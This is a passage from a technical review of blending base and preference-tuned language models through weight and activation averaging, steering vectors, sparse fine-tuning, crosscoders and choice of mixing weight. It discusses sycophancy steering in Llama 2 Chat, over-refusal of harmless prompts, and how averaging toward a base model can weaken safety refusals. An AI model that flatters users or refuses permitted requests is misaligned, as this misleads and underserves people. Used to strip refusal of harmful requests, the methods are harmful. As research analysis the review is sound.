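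Most of these comparisons involve two tuned models rather than a tuned model and its starting checkpoint. One test is closer to the latter case. The researchers added 0.4Δ to the pre-trained weights in one copy and subtracted it in another, and found that the two copies' activations averaged to approximately those of the pre-trained model. All three models lie on the line that weight averaging uses, at α = 0.4, −0.4 and 0, but the test provides little evidence about the range between 0.4 and 1.

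They also averaged the activations of two tuned models at the ninth block of a vision transformer and passed the result to the pre-trained model's remaining layers. The combination did well on both tasks, whereas activations from just one tuned model worked only on that model's task. With another vision model, they subtracted the activation change that tuning had produced, which sharply reduced accuracy on the tuned task but hardly changed accuracy on the pre-training task. So, at least in these models, the later layers could process activations that had not occurred during training.

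If the same linearity holds for preference-tuned language models, any quantity computed as a weighted sum of the activations should change linearly with α. For example, if such a measure of sycophancy is 2 in the starting checkpoint and 6 in the tuned model, it should be 3 at α = 0.25. If a benchmark score jumps between α = 0.9 and 1, as some of Hu's did, the jump would then have to come from a threshold later in the computation or from the scoring.

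Zhou and colleagues left large language models to future work. In Liu's results on Zephyr-7B, averaging the weights did worse than mixing the logits, which suggests that the two methods do not produce exactly the same outputs.

When the test is run on a language model, cosine similarity can make a poor match look good. Suppose the starting checkpoint's activation is (10, 0) and the tuned model's is (10, 2), so their average is (10, 1). If the weight-averaged model gives (10, 0), it has missed the change entirely. But one minus its cosine with the average is only 0.005, compared with a baseline of 0.019 between the two original models. It would be better to divide the error by the distance between the two models' activations. That gives 0.5 here, the same score as ignoring the tuned model altogether.

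### Copying activations from a tuned model into its base

In the best-known cross-model patching experiment, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, 2024) tested a simple skill. They told models what was in each of seven boxes, in statements such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and asked what one box contained. They compared the base model Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions, two of which had trained on arithmetic.

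They first looked for the attention heads in Llama-7B that do this task, and found 72 that reproduced its full accuracy when they replaced every other head's output with its average. They then tested the same 72 heads in the tuned models:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, all heads | Accuracy, 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (base model) | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations with users | 67% | 65% |
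| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. The arithmetic models used about 175 heads, which roughly included the original 72.

The heads fall into four groups. One collects information about each part of the list, another finds the position of the right object, a third passes that position on, and the last looks up the object at that position. To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of each group from Goat-7B and FLoat-7B into Llama-7B. Copying the outputs of the heads that look up the object raised Llama-7B to the tuned models' accuracy, and copying those of the heads that pass on the position also helped a lot.

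The smaller gain, from copying only the position, is better evidence that blending could work. The heads that look up the object feed almost directly into the model's choice of word, so copying their outputs largely copies the tuned model's answer. When only the position comes from the tuned model, Llama-7B's own heads still have to use it to find the object. Their success means the two models represent position in compatible ways, which blending requires.

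This is only one task, though, and the models that supplied the activations had learned arithmetic through ordinary fine-tuning. None of the models had gone through preference training. Vicuna-7B, the only chat model, was barely better than its base, so there was almost no gain to transfer. The copying also went from the tuned model to the base. Recovering pre-training behaviour would mean copying the other way, for example to see which of the base model's activations make the tuned model less overconfident.

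### Steering a base model to reason

Patching brings in activations from the tuned model. A stricter test is whether a base model can produce a tuned behaviour using only a few fixed vectors. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, using nine pairs of a base model and its reasoning version, which writes long step-by-step solutions.

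They built each hybrid as follows:

1. **Sort the reasoning into categories.** They averaged the reasoning model's activations over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on them, a small network that describes each activation using a few learned directions. This gave between 5 and 15 categories for each model.
2. **Train a vector for each category.** Added to the base model's activations about 37% of the way up, the vector should make the base model predict the token the reasoning model would write.
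3. **Let the base model write, with help.** The reasoning model reads the same text. Where both predict the same next token, the hybrid writes it. Where they disagree, the autoencoder picks a category from the reasoning model's activation, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model. A small trained network sets the strength.

The main measure is how much of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models the hybrid closed. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B and three reasoning models built on it:

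| Reasoning model | Training | Base, hybrid and reasoning model on GSM8K | Gap closed, GSM8K | Gap closed, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 69.5%, 95.5%, 97.2% | 94% | 60% |
| R1-Distill | SFT on another model's solutions | 69.4%, 78.4%, 97.6% | 32% | 15% |
| QwQ | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 69.7%, 77.9%, 97.9% | 29% | 14% |

Across all sizes and three sets of problems, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for the four models trained with reinforcement learning. The paper reports 11% for the four trained with SFT, which matches the average over GSM8K and MATH500. Including the third set lowers that average to about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly taught the models when to use reasoning steps that the base models could already perform, while SFT taught new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors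 may have been worse at capturing what SFT changed.

The controls support the claim that the vectors matter. In two of the models trained with reinforcement learning, the full method closed about 77% of the gap. With randomly chosen categories, it closed only 20% to 28%, and random vectors of the same length made the base model worse. Steering at random positions made the smaller model slightly worse and closed 28% of the gap for the larger one.

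The hybrid still depends on the reasoning model, which runs throughout, and every disagreement between the two models marks a place where the base model might be about to go wrong. The hybrid therefore takes about as much compute as running both models, even though it steers only 5% to 12% of the tokens in the models trained with reinforcement learning.

Part of the gap may also have little to do with reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5% on GSM8K, below the 7-billion-parameter model (71.5%) and the 14-billion-parameter model (77.3%). The largest model is unlikely to be the worst at grade-school maths. The base models probably lose points for errors such as answering in the wrong format or failing to stop, and steering could fix some of those too.

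The 76% figure probably does not apply to chat models. Open-Reasoner-Zero learned from rewards for correct answers, starting directly from the base model, whereas a chat model usually goes through SFT before preference training. QwQ's order of training is closer to a chat model's, and its hybrid closed only about 20% of the gap.

### Steering a chat model away from sycophancy

The steering experiment closest to the unwanted behaviours that averaging might remove is *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* by Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023). They worked with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. For sycophancy, they took questions with two answers, one of which agreed with the user's view. They ran the model on each question twice, once ending in each answer letter, and averaged the differences in activations at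 that letter:

v = average of [ h(question, sycophantic letter) − h(question, other letter) ]

They then added or subtracted v at every token after the user's prompt. When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, the smaller model called it a great idea with v added but, with v subtracted, wrote that it could not recommend the diet.

The measured effects on sycophancy are less dramatic:

| Measure | v subtracted | No steering | v added |
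|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, average probability of the sycophantic answer | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 7B, sycophancy in free text, as rated by GPT-4 (out of 10) | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| 13B, average probability of the correct answer on MMLU | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

On the multiple-choice questions, adding the sycophancy vector also made the larger model slightly less sycophantic, so adding the vector doesn't reliably increase sycophancy there. With only 50 test questions, small differences may be noise. The free-text scores move in the expected order, but the unsteered model hardly flattered anyone, so there was little sycophancy to remove. Other behaviours responded better. The probability of answers showing corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction or modification, went from 0.45 to 0.57 to 0.83.

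Selective steering can still have side effects. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the model's MMLU score from 0.63 to 0.58. The paper describes the loss of general ability as minimal, but the researchers had reduced each question to two options, so guessing gives 0.5. The model therefore lost more than a third of its margin over guessing.

Vectors computed from the Llama 2 base model also steered the chat model, especially at layers 10 to 15, so the base model must represent the difference between these answers much as the chat model does, and RLHF left that representation largely in place. Averaging the weights could change how strongly this representation affects the model's answers, but is unlikely to remove it. Subtracting v from the chat model's activations doesn't restore the base model's behaviour, because v is computed by contrasting answers, not models. Steering can make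 the chat model less sycophantic than its base, which no exact blend with α between 0 and 1 could do along that direction.

One remedy for the fixed push is to learn a shift that depends on the activation. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) first switch off single components to find which ones make a preferred answer more or less likely. They then train small controllers at a few of those components, with the model's weights frozen. A controller can be a constant vector or a low-rank map, BAh, whose output changes with the activation h. They report results competitive with DPO on answering from supplied text, controlling sentiment and summarising, using between 256 and 16,384 trained parameters. The comparison did not match training data or compute, and their models started from SFT or instruction-tuned checkpoints. Unlike averaging, the method needs preference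 data, but a developer can switch the controllers off at any time.

### A sweep over blended activations

None of these experiments blends a base model's activations with those of its preference-tuned version, varies α and measures unwanted behaviours. The experiment would need a model family with a public base model, SFT checkpoint and tuned model, such as OLMo-2. It could run as follows:

1. Give both models exactly the same tokens, preferably in a plain "User:" and "Assistant:" format, because the base model may never have seen the chat markers.
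2. Blend at several depths, with α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and finish with the tuned model's upper layers. At α = 1 the output must match the tuned model exactly, which checks the code.
3. Repeat with the SFT checkpoint in place of the base model, to separate the effects of preference training from those of SFT.
4. Measure changed answers after a user objects, needless and justified refusals, calibration, variety and instruction following, mostly in free text.

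The sweep needs controls, because any disturbance to the activations might make a model refuse less or give more varied outputs. One control is to add a random vector of the same length as the shift that blending produces. If sycophancy falls just as much, the blend is damaging the model instead of recovering pre-training behaviour. Another is to use the shift from a different prompt. If this works as well as the prompt's own shift, the shift doesn't depend on the input, and a single steering vector made from the average difference between the models' activations could replace the second model.

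The comparison should also include weight averages and mixed logits from the same pair of models. The same α can have quite different effects in each method, so comparing them at settings where they follow instructions equally well would be fairer. The experiment should also record the weight-averaged model's activations at every layer to show how far they differ from the average of the two models' activations, and whether the difference grows where the benchmark scores jump.

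## What fine-tuning changes inside the network

The success of weight averaging suggests that fine-tuning may build nothing new. If every model on the straight line between a base model and its tuned version works, perhaps tuning only strengthened or weakened parts of the existing network. Recovering pre-training behaviour would then only require reversing those changes.

The argument has three steps:

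1. Every average on the line performs about as well as the two original models (linear mode connectivity).
2. Averages can perform well only if both models keep the same features in the same places.
3. If they do, tuning can only have changed how strongly those features act.

The first step holds for several pairs of models when they are tested on exam questions, but it fails for some pairs when they are tested on following instructions. The second step is plausible because a tuned model keeps the base model's neuron order. The third step doesn't follow, because tuning can add a feature in a place that the base model wasn't using.

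Suppose a neuron in the base model has input weights of zero and so never responds. Tuning gives it weights that detect something the base model did not detect, such as a user objecting to an answer. A simple neuron outputs its weighted input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so if the tuned model's weights have share α in the average, the detector responds at α times its full strength. If the correct response is 1 and the tuned neuron gives exactly that, the squared error of the averaged model is (1−α)². As α goes from 0 to 1, this error falls from 1 to 0 and never rises above the straight line between those values, so there is no loss barrier between the two models even though tuning created a new detector.

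A low-loss path between the base and tuned weights shows that the two are compatible, but not whether tuning built anything new. A loss barrier between them wouldn't prove that it did, because reordering a network's neurons can create a barrier without changing what the network computes. To find out, researchers have to look at the changes themselves.

### How many weights change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released checkpoints from before and after training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001.

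| Training | Learned from | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, Tülu 3 8B | Preferences | 81.4% |
| DPO, Tülu 3 70B | Preferences | 95.2% |
| SimPO (a relative of DPO), Llama 3 8B | Preferences | 86.5% |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning), DeepSeekMath 7B | Maths with checkable answers | 68.5% |
| GRPO, DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Problems with checkable answers | 86.0% |
| SFT, several models | Example answers | 6–15% |
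| DPO, Zephyr-7B | Preferences | 7.7% |

Mukherjee and colleagues use "reinforcement learning" for all of these methods except SFT, including DPO and similar methods, which provide the evidence about preference training. The models trained with reinforcement learning in the narrower sense all learned from problems with checkable answers. None of the models were trained as InstructGPT was, using PPO against a reward model trained on human rankings.

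Averaging the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model with its SFT checkpoint leaves about four fifths of the weights unchanged, whatever α is. Averaging it with the base model would change far more of them, because SFT changes most weights.

Unlike the other DPO models, Zephyr-7B, which Liu and colleagues used to compare averaged weights with mixed logits, changed densely. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this to training on answers unlike the model's own. The same factor seems to explain the SFT results, since fine-tuning a Qwen model on its own best answers left 91% of its weights unchanged. The KL penalty made almost no difference, with 69.8% of weights unchanged in a model trained with it and 68.8% in one trained without it.

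Some of this sparsity probably comes from rounding, because all the models used bfloat16. If training shifts a weight near 0.02 by much less than 0.0001, the change disappears when the developers save the model, so the weight looks unchanged.

The changes are also spread across the network, with a similar share of weights changed in nearly all matrices in every layer, except the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. The average update had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, meaning that it affected almost every direction in which a matrix can respond. An update can do this by changing very few entries. Altering only the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix changes 0.02% of its entries but can change its output for any input. Rank counts weak and strong directions equally, so the figure doesn't show that all the directions matter.

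When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated DPO with a different random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed had also changed in the first run, compared with 37% expected by chance. This result does fit the theory that tuning works with existing parts, since it suggests that the starting checkpoint helps determine where training changes the weights.

### Learning by deletion

Training may change more weights than it needs to. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*. Their method, Deletion Tuning, sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

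It works on the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the parts of a transformer that process each token separately, whereas attention moves information between tokens. Each MLP has a matrix called the gate projection, which controls how much of each neuron's signal gets through. Deletion Tuning gives every weight in that matrix a trainable number G. The finished model uses

W_new = W if G > 0, and 0 otherwise

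A hard switch provides no useful gradient, so during training the method multiplies W by the logistic function σ(sG) instead. In the reinforcement learning runs, the sharpness s rises from 1,000 to 10,000, which gradually brings the function closer to a hard switch.

These runs used GRPO on maths problems and deleted fewer than 0.05% of each model's weights:

| Model | Test | Before training | Full fine-tuning | Deletion Tuning |
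|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K | 1.21% | 60.50% | 54.44% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 60.27% | 83.24% | 83.55% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Six maths tests | 37.73% | 44.35% | 41.98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Six maths tests | 40.18% | 51.89% | 52.32% |
| Qwen3 30B | Six maths tests | 49.41% | 58.43% | 58.54% |

The larger models match full fine-tuning. For the smaller ones, Lu and colleagues report 90% to 99% of its accuracy, but this overstates the method's effect because the models had much of that accuracy before training. Qwen2.5 3B achieved only 64% of the gain from full fine-tuning. An earlier version of the paper, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation*, reports that the gap to full fine-tuning narrows steadily as models grow, but in the later results the Qwen gap widens from 1.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 2.4 at 3 billion, then disappears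 at 7 billion.

Ordinary pruning, which involves no training and deletes weights that look unimportant, raised no model's score by more than 2.4 points, even at the best of eight pruning levels. The gains therefore come from learning which weights to delete.

This may be weaker evidence than it looks that the skill was already in the network, because removing a connection can change what a neuron computes. If a neuron responds when a + b − c is positive, deleting its third weight makes it respond when a + b is positive, regardless of c. Many such edits could add up to a new computation. The choice of which weights to delete can also hold a lot of information. For Llama 3 8B, the compressed list of deletions takes 8.4 megabytes, or about 67 million bits. Some of those bits are noise, because training starts with about 0.18% of the gate weights already switched off, mostly at random.

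Lu and colleagues argue that the models gained new abilities. Given 128 attempts at each problem, the untrained Qwen2.5 7B solved 74.0% of the maths problems and the deletion-tuned version solved 80.1%. But failing 128 times doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. If it solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it still has about a 53% chance of failing all 128 attempts. Some of the gains also probably have little to do with maths. Llama 3.2 1B was already instruction-tuned but started at 1.2%, while the 3-billion-parameter version started at 53.5%, which suggests that the smaller model was losing points for the format of its answers.

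Deletion Tuning also worked for SFT. On exam questions and reasoning puzzles, a 3-billion-parameter Llama tuned this way matched a fully fine-tuned one. SFT normally changes most of a model's weights, but evidently it doesn't always need to, so the size of the change is a poor measure of how much the model learned.

The number of changed weights doesn't predict forgetting either. Lu and colleagues trained three sizes of Llama on GSM8K and tracked their scores on six tests of other abilities. Deletion Tuning kept the average score within one point of its original level. Full fine-tuning lowered it by 1.3 to 3.1 points, and training small random sets of weights or LoRA adapters lowered it by up to 5.4. One of the random sets contained 0.05% of the weights, about as many as Deletion Tuning deletes. A sparse Δ can therefore still cause a lot of forgetting for averaging to repair.

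None of these experiments used human preferences. They covered maths, knowledge questions, reasoning puzzles and tool use, so they don't show that a few deleted weights could account for sycophancy, hedging or a loss of variety.

### Moving refusal from one model to another

Copying weights between models gives more direct evidence about refusal, a behaviour that preference training often targets. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from two models trained to refuse harmful requests into counterparts without that training. This is a special case of averaging, with α = 1 in the parts that come from the safety-trained model and 0 everywhere else.

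The models compared with the safety-trained ones were not clearly base models. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that had already been fine-tuned. The paper identifies the other as Llama-3.1-8B but says that its safety-trained partner came from the instruction-tuned version. The experiment therefore concerns added safety training, and neither pair isolates the effect of RLHF.

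For each test, the researchers kept up to 30 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered. They then counted refusals by the hybrids:

| Weights copied | Qwen pair (TwinPrompt, SGXSTest, AdvBench) | Llama pair (same tests) | Qwen pair, larger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5, 2 and 10 of 30 | 5, 0 and 0 of 30 | 8 of 100 |
| All MLP weights | 19, 17 and 27 of 30 | 21, 4 and 17 of 30 | 61 of 100 |

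Copying the MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights in every comparison. This may be partly because the MLPs in these architectures hold roughly four to seven times as many weights as attention does. Copying the MLP weights also carried over needless refusals. In the larger test, the MLP hybrid refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts chosen as likely to trigger over-refusal, while the attention hybrid refused 2.

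Zong and colleagues also conclude that refusal is concentrated in layers 8 to 11. When they added MLP blocks of four layers one at a time, always choosing the block that helped most, these layers came first in all six searches. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the block restored only slightly more refusals than the next best in the larger test (13, compared with 11). In one of the six searches, no single block restored any refusals, so a tie-break on other safe answers decided the order. Copying half of the network at a time also gave inconsistent results. The upper half restored more refusals in the larger Qwen test (44, compared with 24), but on TwinPrompt the lower half of the Llama model restored 18 and the upper half none.

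The effects of the blocks don't simply add up. As the researchers added MLP blocks in the larger test, refusals rose from 13 to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64, then fell to 61 with the last block. Refusals also fell at some point in five of the six original searches. The drops are small, at most five prompts, and choosing the best block each time slightly inflates the scores before a drop. Clearer evidence of interaction comes from comparing the hybrids with the complete safety-trained model, which refuses all 100 prompts because the researchers selected only prompts it refused. The MLP and attention hybrids together account for at most 69 of these refusals, so at least 31 prompts need weights from both (or from the few parts that neither transplant copied).

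Averaging scales down the changes in every block at once, so interactions between blocks affect how quickly a behaviour fades. Suppose two blocks each raise the log-odds of refusal by 1 alone, but by 6 together. The separate effects account for 2 and the interaction for 4. At α = 0.5, the separate effects halve to 1. The interaction depends on the product of the two changes, so it falls to a quarter, which is also 1. The total is 2, a third of the full effect.

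Averaging can increase refusals if the blocks interfere with each other. Suppose two blocks each raise the log-odds of refusal by 4 alone but by only 3 together. At α = 0.8, their separate effects add 6.4 and the interference subtracts 3.2. The total is 3.2, so the averaged model refuses slightly more often than the tuned model.

The error formula for weight averaging, −½α(1−α)ΔᵀHΔ, already includes such interactions. If Δ_i is the part of Δ in block i, then

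ΔᵀHΔ = Σ_i Σ_j Δ_iᵀ H_ij Δ_j

and the terms with i ≠ j describe how the change in one block alters the effect of another. The transplants suggest that these terms are not negligible for refusal. They are also a reason to choose the ratios for different blocks jointly, as Lin's HMA does, since the best ratio for one block may depend on the others.

### Refusal in base models

Base models already have some of the behaviour that safety training strengthens. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to three base models. Llama 3 8B refused 48% of them, Qwen2.5 7B 35% and Mistral 7B 16%. The models may have learned to refuse from chatbot conversations in their pre-training text.

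The researchers then looked for a refusal circuit, a small set of MLP neurons that can produce refusals without the others. They froze each model's weights and trained an on/off switch for each neuron. In all three models, they found a circuit with under 1% of the neurons, and it was enough for the model to refuse every harmful request in a separate test.

That result is less conclusive than it seems, because the search may have partly created the behaviour it found. Deletion Tuning shows that choosing which parts of a network to keep is a powerful form of training. Refusing every harmful request also doesn't show that the isolated circuit can recognise harm, since a network with most of its MLP neurons switched off might refuse everything. The circuit needs to be tested on harmless requests too. The refusals by the intact base models are better evidence, because they involve no search.

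Yu and colleagues also tracked the circuit while they used SFT to train Llama 3 8B to refuse. At each checkpoint they restarted the search from the previous circuit and measured overlap, the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either. Overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 0.98 at the start to 0.78 after 20 checkpoints. After several steps of training, the circuits had an overlap of about 0.60 with the base model's circuit.

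They interpret this as gradual turnover in the neurons behind refusal. But independent searches at a single checkpoint overlapped by only 0.26, which is far above chance for such small sets but means many different circuits can produce refusal. Some of the apparent turnover could therefore come from the search moving between equally good circuits. Repeating the restarted search on an unchanging model would show how much of the turnover arises this way.

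If refusal training spills over into neurons that other skills depend on, Yu and colleagues suggest, it could cause the alignment tax. They tested this by allowing safety training to change only the circuit's neurons. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B with SFT:

| Neurons that training could change | Harmful requests answered (HarmBench) | GSM8K | Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
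| None (base model) | 50.3% | 50.3% | 0.8% |
| All, using LoRA | 17.0% | 45.8% | 18.8% |
| A random set of equal size | 18.9% | 49.1% | 2.8% |
| The refusal circuit | 5.7% | 48.9% | 1.6% |

Restricting training preserved maths performance, but the random set preserved it just as well as the circuit. How much of the network is trained seems to matter more for the alignment tax than whether training avoids particular neurons. The circuit's advantage was in safety, but it depended on the test. The circuit-trained model answered 62.0% of XSTest's harmful prompts, compared with 50.5% for ordinary LoRA.

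### The superficial alignment hypothesis

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and skills in pre-training, and alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. This is a broader version of the theory that tuning only adjusts what is already in the model.

Two findings suggest that fine-tuning builds on what the base model can already do. Base models already refuse some requests, so safety training can build on that behaviour. Venhoff also found that steering vectors could make a base model reproduce most of the gains from reinforcement learning. But the same method closed only about a tenth of the gap for reasoning models trained with SFT.

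Scale AI has reported evidence against the hypothesis. In its experiments, skill after post-training grew as a power law in the number of training examples, so each tenfold increase in examples cut the error by the same proportion. For example, if the first tenfold increase cuts the error from 50% to 35%, the next cuts it to about 25%. A model that only had to learn a style should stop improving after relatively few examples.

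Steady improvement doesn't prove that fine-tuning teaches new skills, because more examples might also make an existing skill more reliable. Still, a change that keeps improving performance on difficult problems is hard to call superficial. The hypothesis seems more convincing for tone and refusal than for maths, and for reinforcement learning than for SFT. If SFT does teach more new skills than reinforcement learning, there is a stronger case for averaging the RLHF-tuned model with the SFT checkpoint instead of the base model.

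### Looking for features that only the chat model has

Crosscoders offer a more direct way to tell new features from old ones. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It describes both models' activations for the same text using one list of features, but each feature has a separate direction in each model:

h_base ≈ Σ_j f_j d_j,base + b_base
h_chat ≈ Σ_j f_j d_j,chat + b_chat

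Here f_j is how active feature j is, the d's are its directions and the b's are constants. A direction's length shows how strongly the feature appears in that model, so researchers compare lengths:

R_j = ½ [ 1 + (|d_j,chat| − |d_j,base|) / max(|d_j,chat|, |d_j,base|) ]

An R near 0.5 means that both models have the feature, and an R near 1 means that only the chat model does. If tuning only strengthened or weakened existing features, R would vary, but few features should reach 1.

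Early work with crosscoders found many chat-only features, but *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the method can make features look chat-only when they are not. The standard training loss keeps descriptions short by penalising each feature's activity multiplied by the sum of its two lengths, and this penalty causes two kinds of error.

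The first is shrinkage. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and its activity is 1. With a penalty of 0.8 per unit of length, the crosscoder minimises (strength − length)² + 0.8 × length, which makes each length 0.4 shorter than the strength. The chat length becomes 0.6 and the base length becomes zero. R is then 1 instead of 0.8, so tuning appears to have created a feature that it only strengthened.

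The second is decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared feature into a chat-only copy and a base-only copy. This can happen because the two copies together incur exactly the same sparsity penalty as one shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs that pointed in the same direction.

They checked for both errors in Gemma 2 2B by measuring how well each supposedly chat-only feature explained the base model's activations. Most of the standard crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed the check. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only the most active features in each batch and doesn't penalise length, largely avoided the errors and found more features that were genuinely specific to the chat model. Some of these responded to chat markers, false information or personal questions, and several responded to different reasons for refusing.

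These results are evidence against the strongest form of the theory, that tuning adds no features at all. They also show that tuning amplifies existing features, because shared features were generally stronger in the chat model. But "chat-only" describes a direction at one middle layer of a small model, and the chat model may compute such a feature by combining information that the base model also has.

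Crosscoders can also mislabel features as shared. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that the standard version tends to favour shared features, and reserves some features for each model to counter this. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found many supposedly shared features whose directions in the two models were unrelated, and some whose directions were opposite. Those models had different architectures, so the problem is probably smaller for a base model and its chat version. Even so, equal lengths alone don't show that two models share a feature, so anyone counting shared features should also compare their directions.

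### Partisan opinions before and after tuning

A behaviour can disappear from a model's answers while the information behind it remains. Tam's *The Neutral Mask* (2026) illustrates this in a study of political text that compares Llama 3.1 8B with its Instruct version. Meta tuned the Instruct version with SFT, rejection sampling and DPO, without reinforcement learning.

The comparison uses a direction from a companion study, Tam's *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), which trained a classifier on the Instruct model's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The direction correctly ranks a Republican tweet against a Democratic one about 93.5% of the time. Strengthening it while the Instruct model writes changes the political content of the output, so the tuned model can still use this information about party.

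Tam then gave both models 84 openings, mostly on politics, history and science, and measured their activations along the direction. The base model's scores ran from −0.50 to 1.25 and the Instruct model's from −0.01 to 0.39, a range less than a quarter as wide. The models' continuations differed in a similar way. After "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the base model continued in the foundation's voice, praising free enterprise and limited government, while the Instruct model described the foundation as a conservative think tank and listed its positions.

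Tam concludes that tuning leaves partisan structure intact but disconnects it from the output. The companion study supports the claim that the structure exists in the Instruct model. It is less clear whether the base model has the same structure, because the classifier was never trained on that model's activations. In another test, Tam added the same features to both models' activations. The base model's text became partisan and the Instruct model's stayed balanced, while the partisan scores shifted equally in both. Only the difference in the text is informative, because adding a fixed vector changes the score by the same amount in any model.

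The prompt format could also explain some of the narrowing. A chat template ends every prompt with the same markers, so activations measured at those markers would look alike whatever the topic. Running both models on identical plain text would remove that possibility.

Other models also become more neutral with tuning. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tested models on politicians' social media posts. The share of neutral answers rose with tuning from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma-3-12B, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen2.5-14B. Tuning mainly made the models less likely to take a side. With neutral and unsure answers excluded, the tuned models' stances were at least as consistent as the base models'.

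Averaging with the base model will probably bring back some of that willingness to take sides. A base model that argues for one side on one prompt and the other side on the next produces varied text, so if a sweep over α measured only variety, the return of partisan answers would look like an improvement.

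## Choosing the mixing weight

A developer who picks the mixing weight α by a single score can end up with a worse model, such as one whose answers are more varied only because they have become partisan. A safer method is to decide first what the model must still be able to do, rule out every α that produces a model that can't do it, and then pick the highest-scoring α from those that remain.

### Requirements before targets

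In symbols, choose the α that gives the highest

T(α), subject to R₁(α) ≥ r₁, R₂(α) ≥ r₂, and so on

T is the target measure, the reason for averaging in the first place. Each R is an ability or safeguard that the model must keep, and each r is the lowest acceptable score. (For calibration error and other measures where lower is better, the inequality flips.)

Choosing the mixing weight by a single weighted total of all the measures would let a gain on one offset a loss on another. With equal weights, a ten-point gain on exam questions would cancel out a drop of ten percentage points in the share of harmful requests refused.

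The developer should set the minimums before the sweep, because it is easy, after seeing eleven rows of results, to choose minimums that a favourite model happens to meet. The candidates should include both original models. If no average meets the minimums, the developer should keep the tuned model.

### The Gemma-3-12B sweep

These are SLERP results from Hu and colleagues:

| α | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro calibration error | IFEval | Hardest MATH problems |
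|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42.35% | 0.024 | 19.41% | 16.31% |
| 0.4 | 44.25% | 0.219 | 40.67% | 38.75% |
| 0.5 | 44.07% | 0.265 | 47.50% | 42.98% |
| 0.8 | 42.13% | 0.395 | 67.10% | 52.87% |
| 0.9 | 41.43% | 0.430 | 76.16% | 55.06% |
| 1 (tuned model) | 39.82% | 0.533 | 77.08% | 55.82% |

Among the averaged models, the one at α = 0.4 has the highest MMLU-Pro accuracy, but it would make a poor assistant because its IFEval score is little more than half the tuned model's. At α = 0.9, the model follows instructions almost as well as the tuned model but recovers only about a fifth of the lost calibration.

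Accuracy is also nearly flat around its peak, staying within half a point between α = 0.2 and 0.6. Over that range, calibration error rises from 0.125 to 0.311 and IFEval from 26.6% to 48.2%, so the choice of α within it should depend on the other measures.

Hu and colleagues suggest α = 0.5 as a simple default that "generalizes well across benchmarks". This is a good choice for Gemma-3-12B on the three tests with fixed answer options (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard), where mean accuracy is highest at α = 0.5, at 47.0% compared with 45.6% for the tuned model. When IFEval and MATH are included, the tuned model scores higher, with a mean of 53.9% compared with 46.3% at α = 0.5 and 53.6% at α = 0.9.

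The other models have the same problem. In all seven SLERP sweeps, the halfway model scored 16 to 49 points below the tuned model on IFEval and 8 to 20 points below it on MATH.

Hu and colleagues also report that as Gemma models grow, the best α for MMLU-Pro and GPQA settles at around 0.4 to 0.5. The MMLU-Pro results fit this, but on GPQA the SLERP peak is at 0.2 for the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.7 for the 27-billion-parameter one. GPQA has few enough questions that noise could move the peak that far. The "sweet spot" they describe depends on what the model is for, so no default α suits every use.

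### A chat assistant

Suppose a developer wants a less overconfident assistant and will accept a loss of at most 2 points each on IFEval and MATH. The minimum scores are then 75.08% and 53.82%, and only the average with α = 0.9 meets both. It lowers calibration error by 0.103 and raises MMLU-Pro accuracy by 1.6 points.

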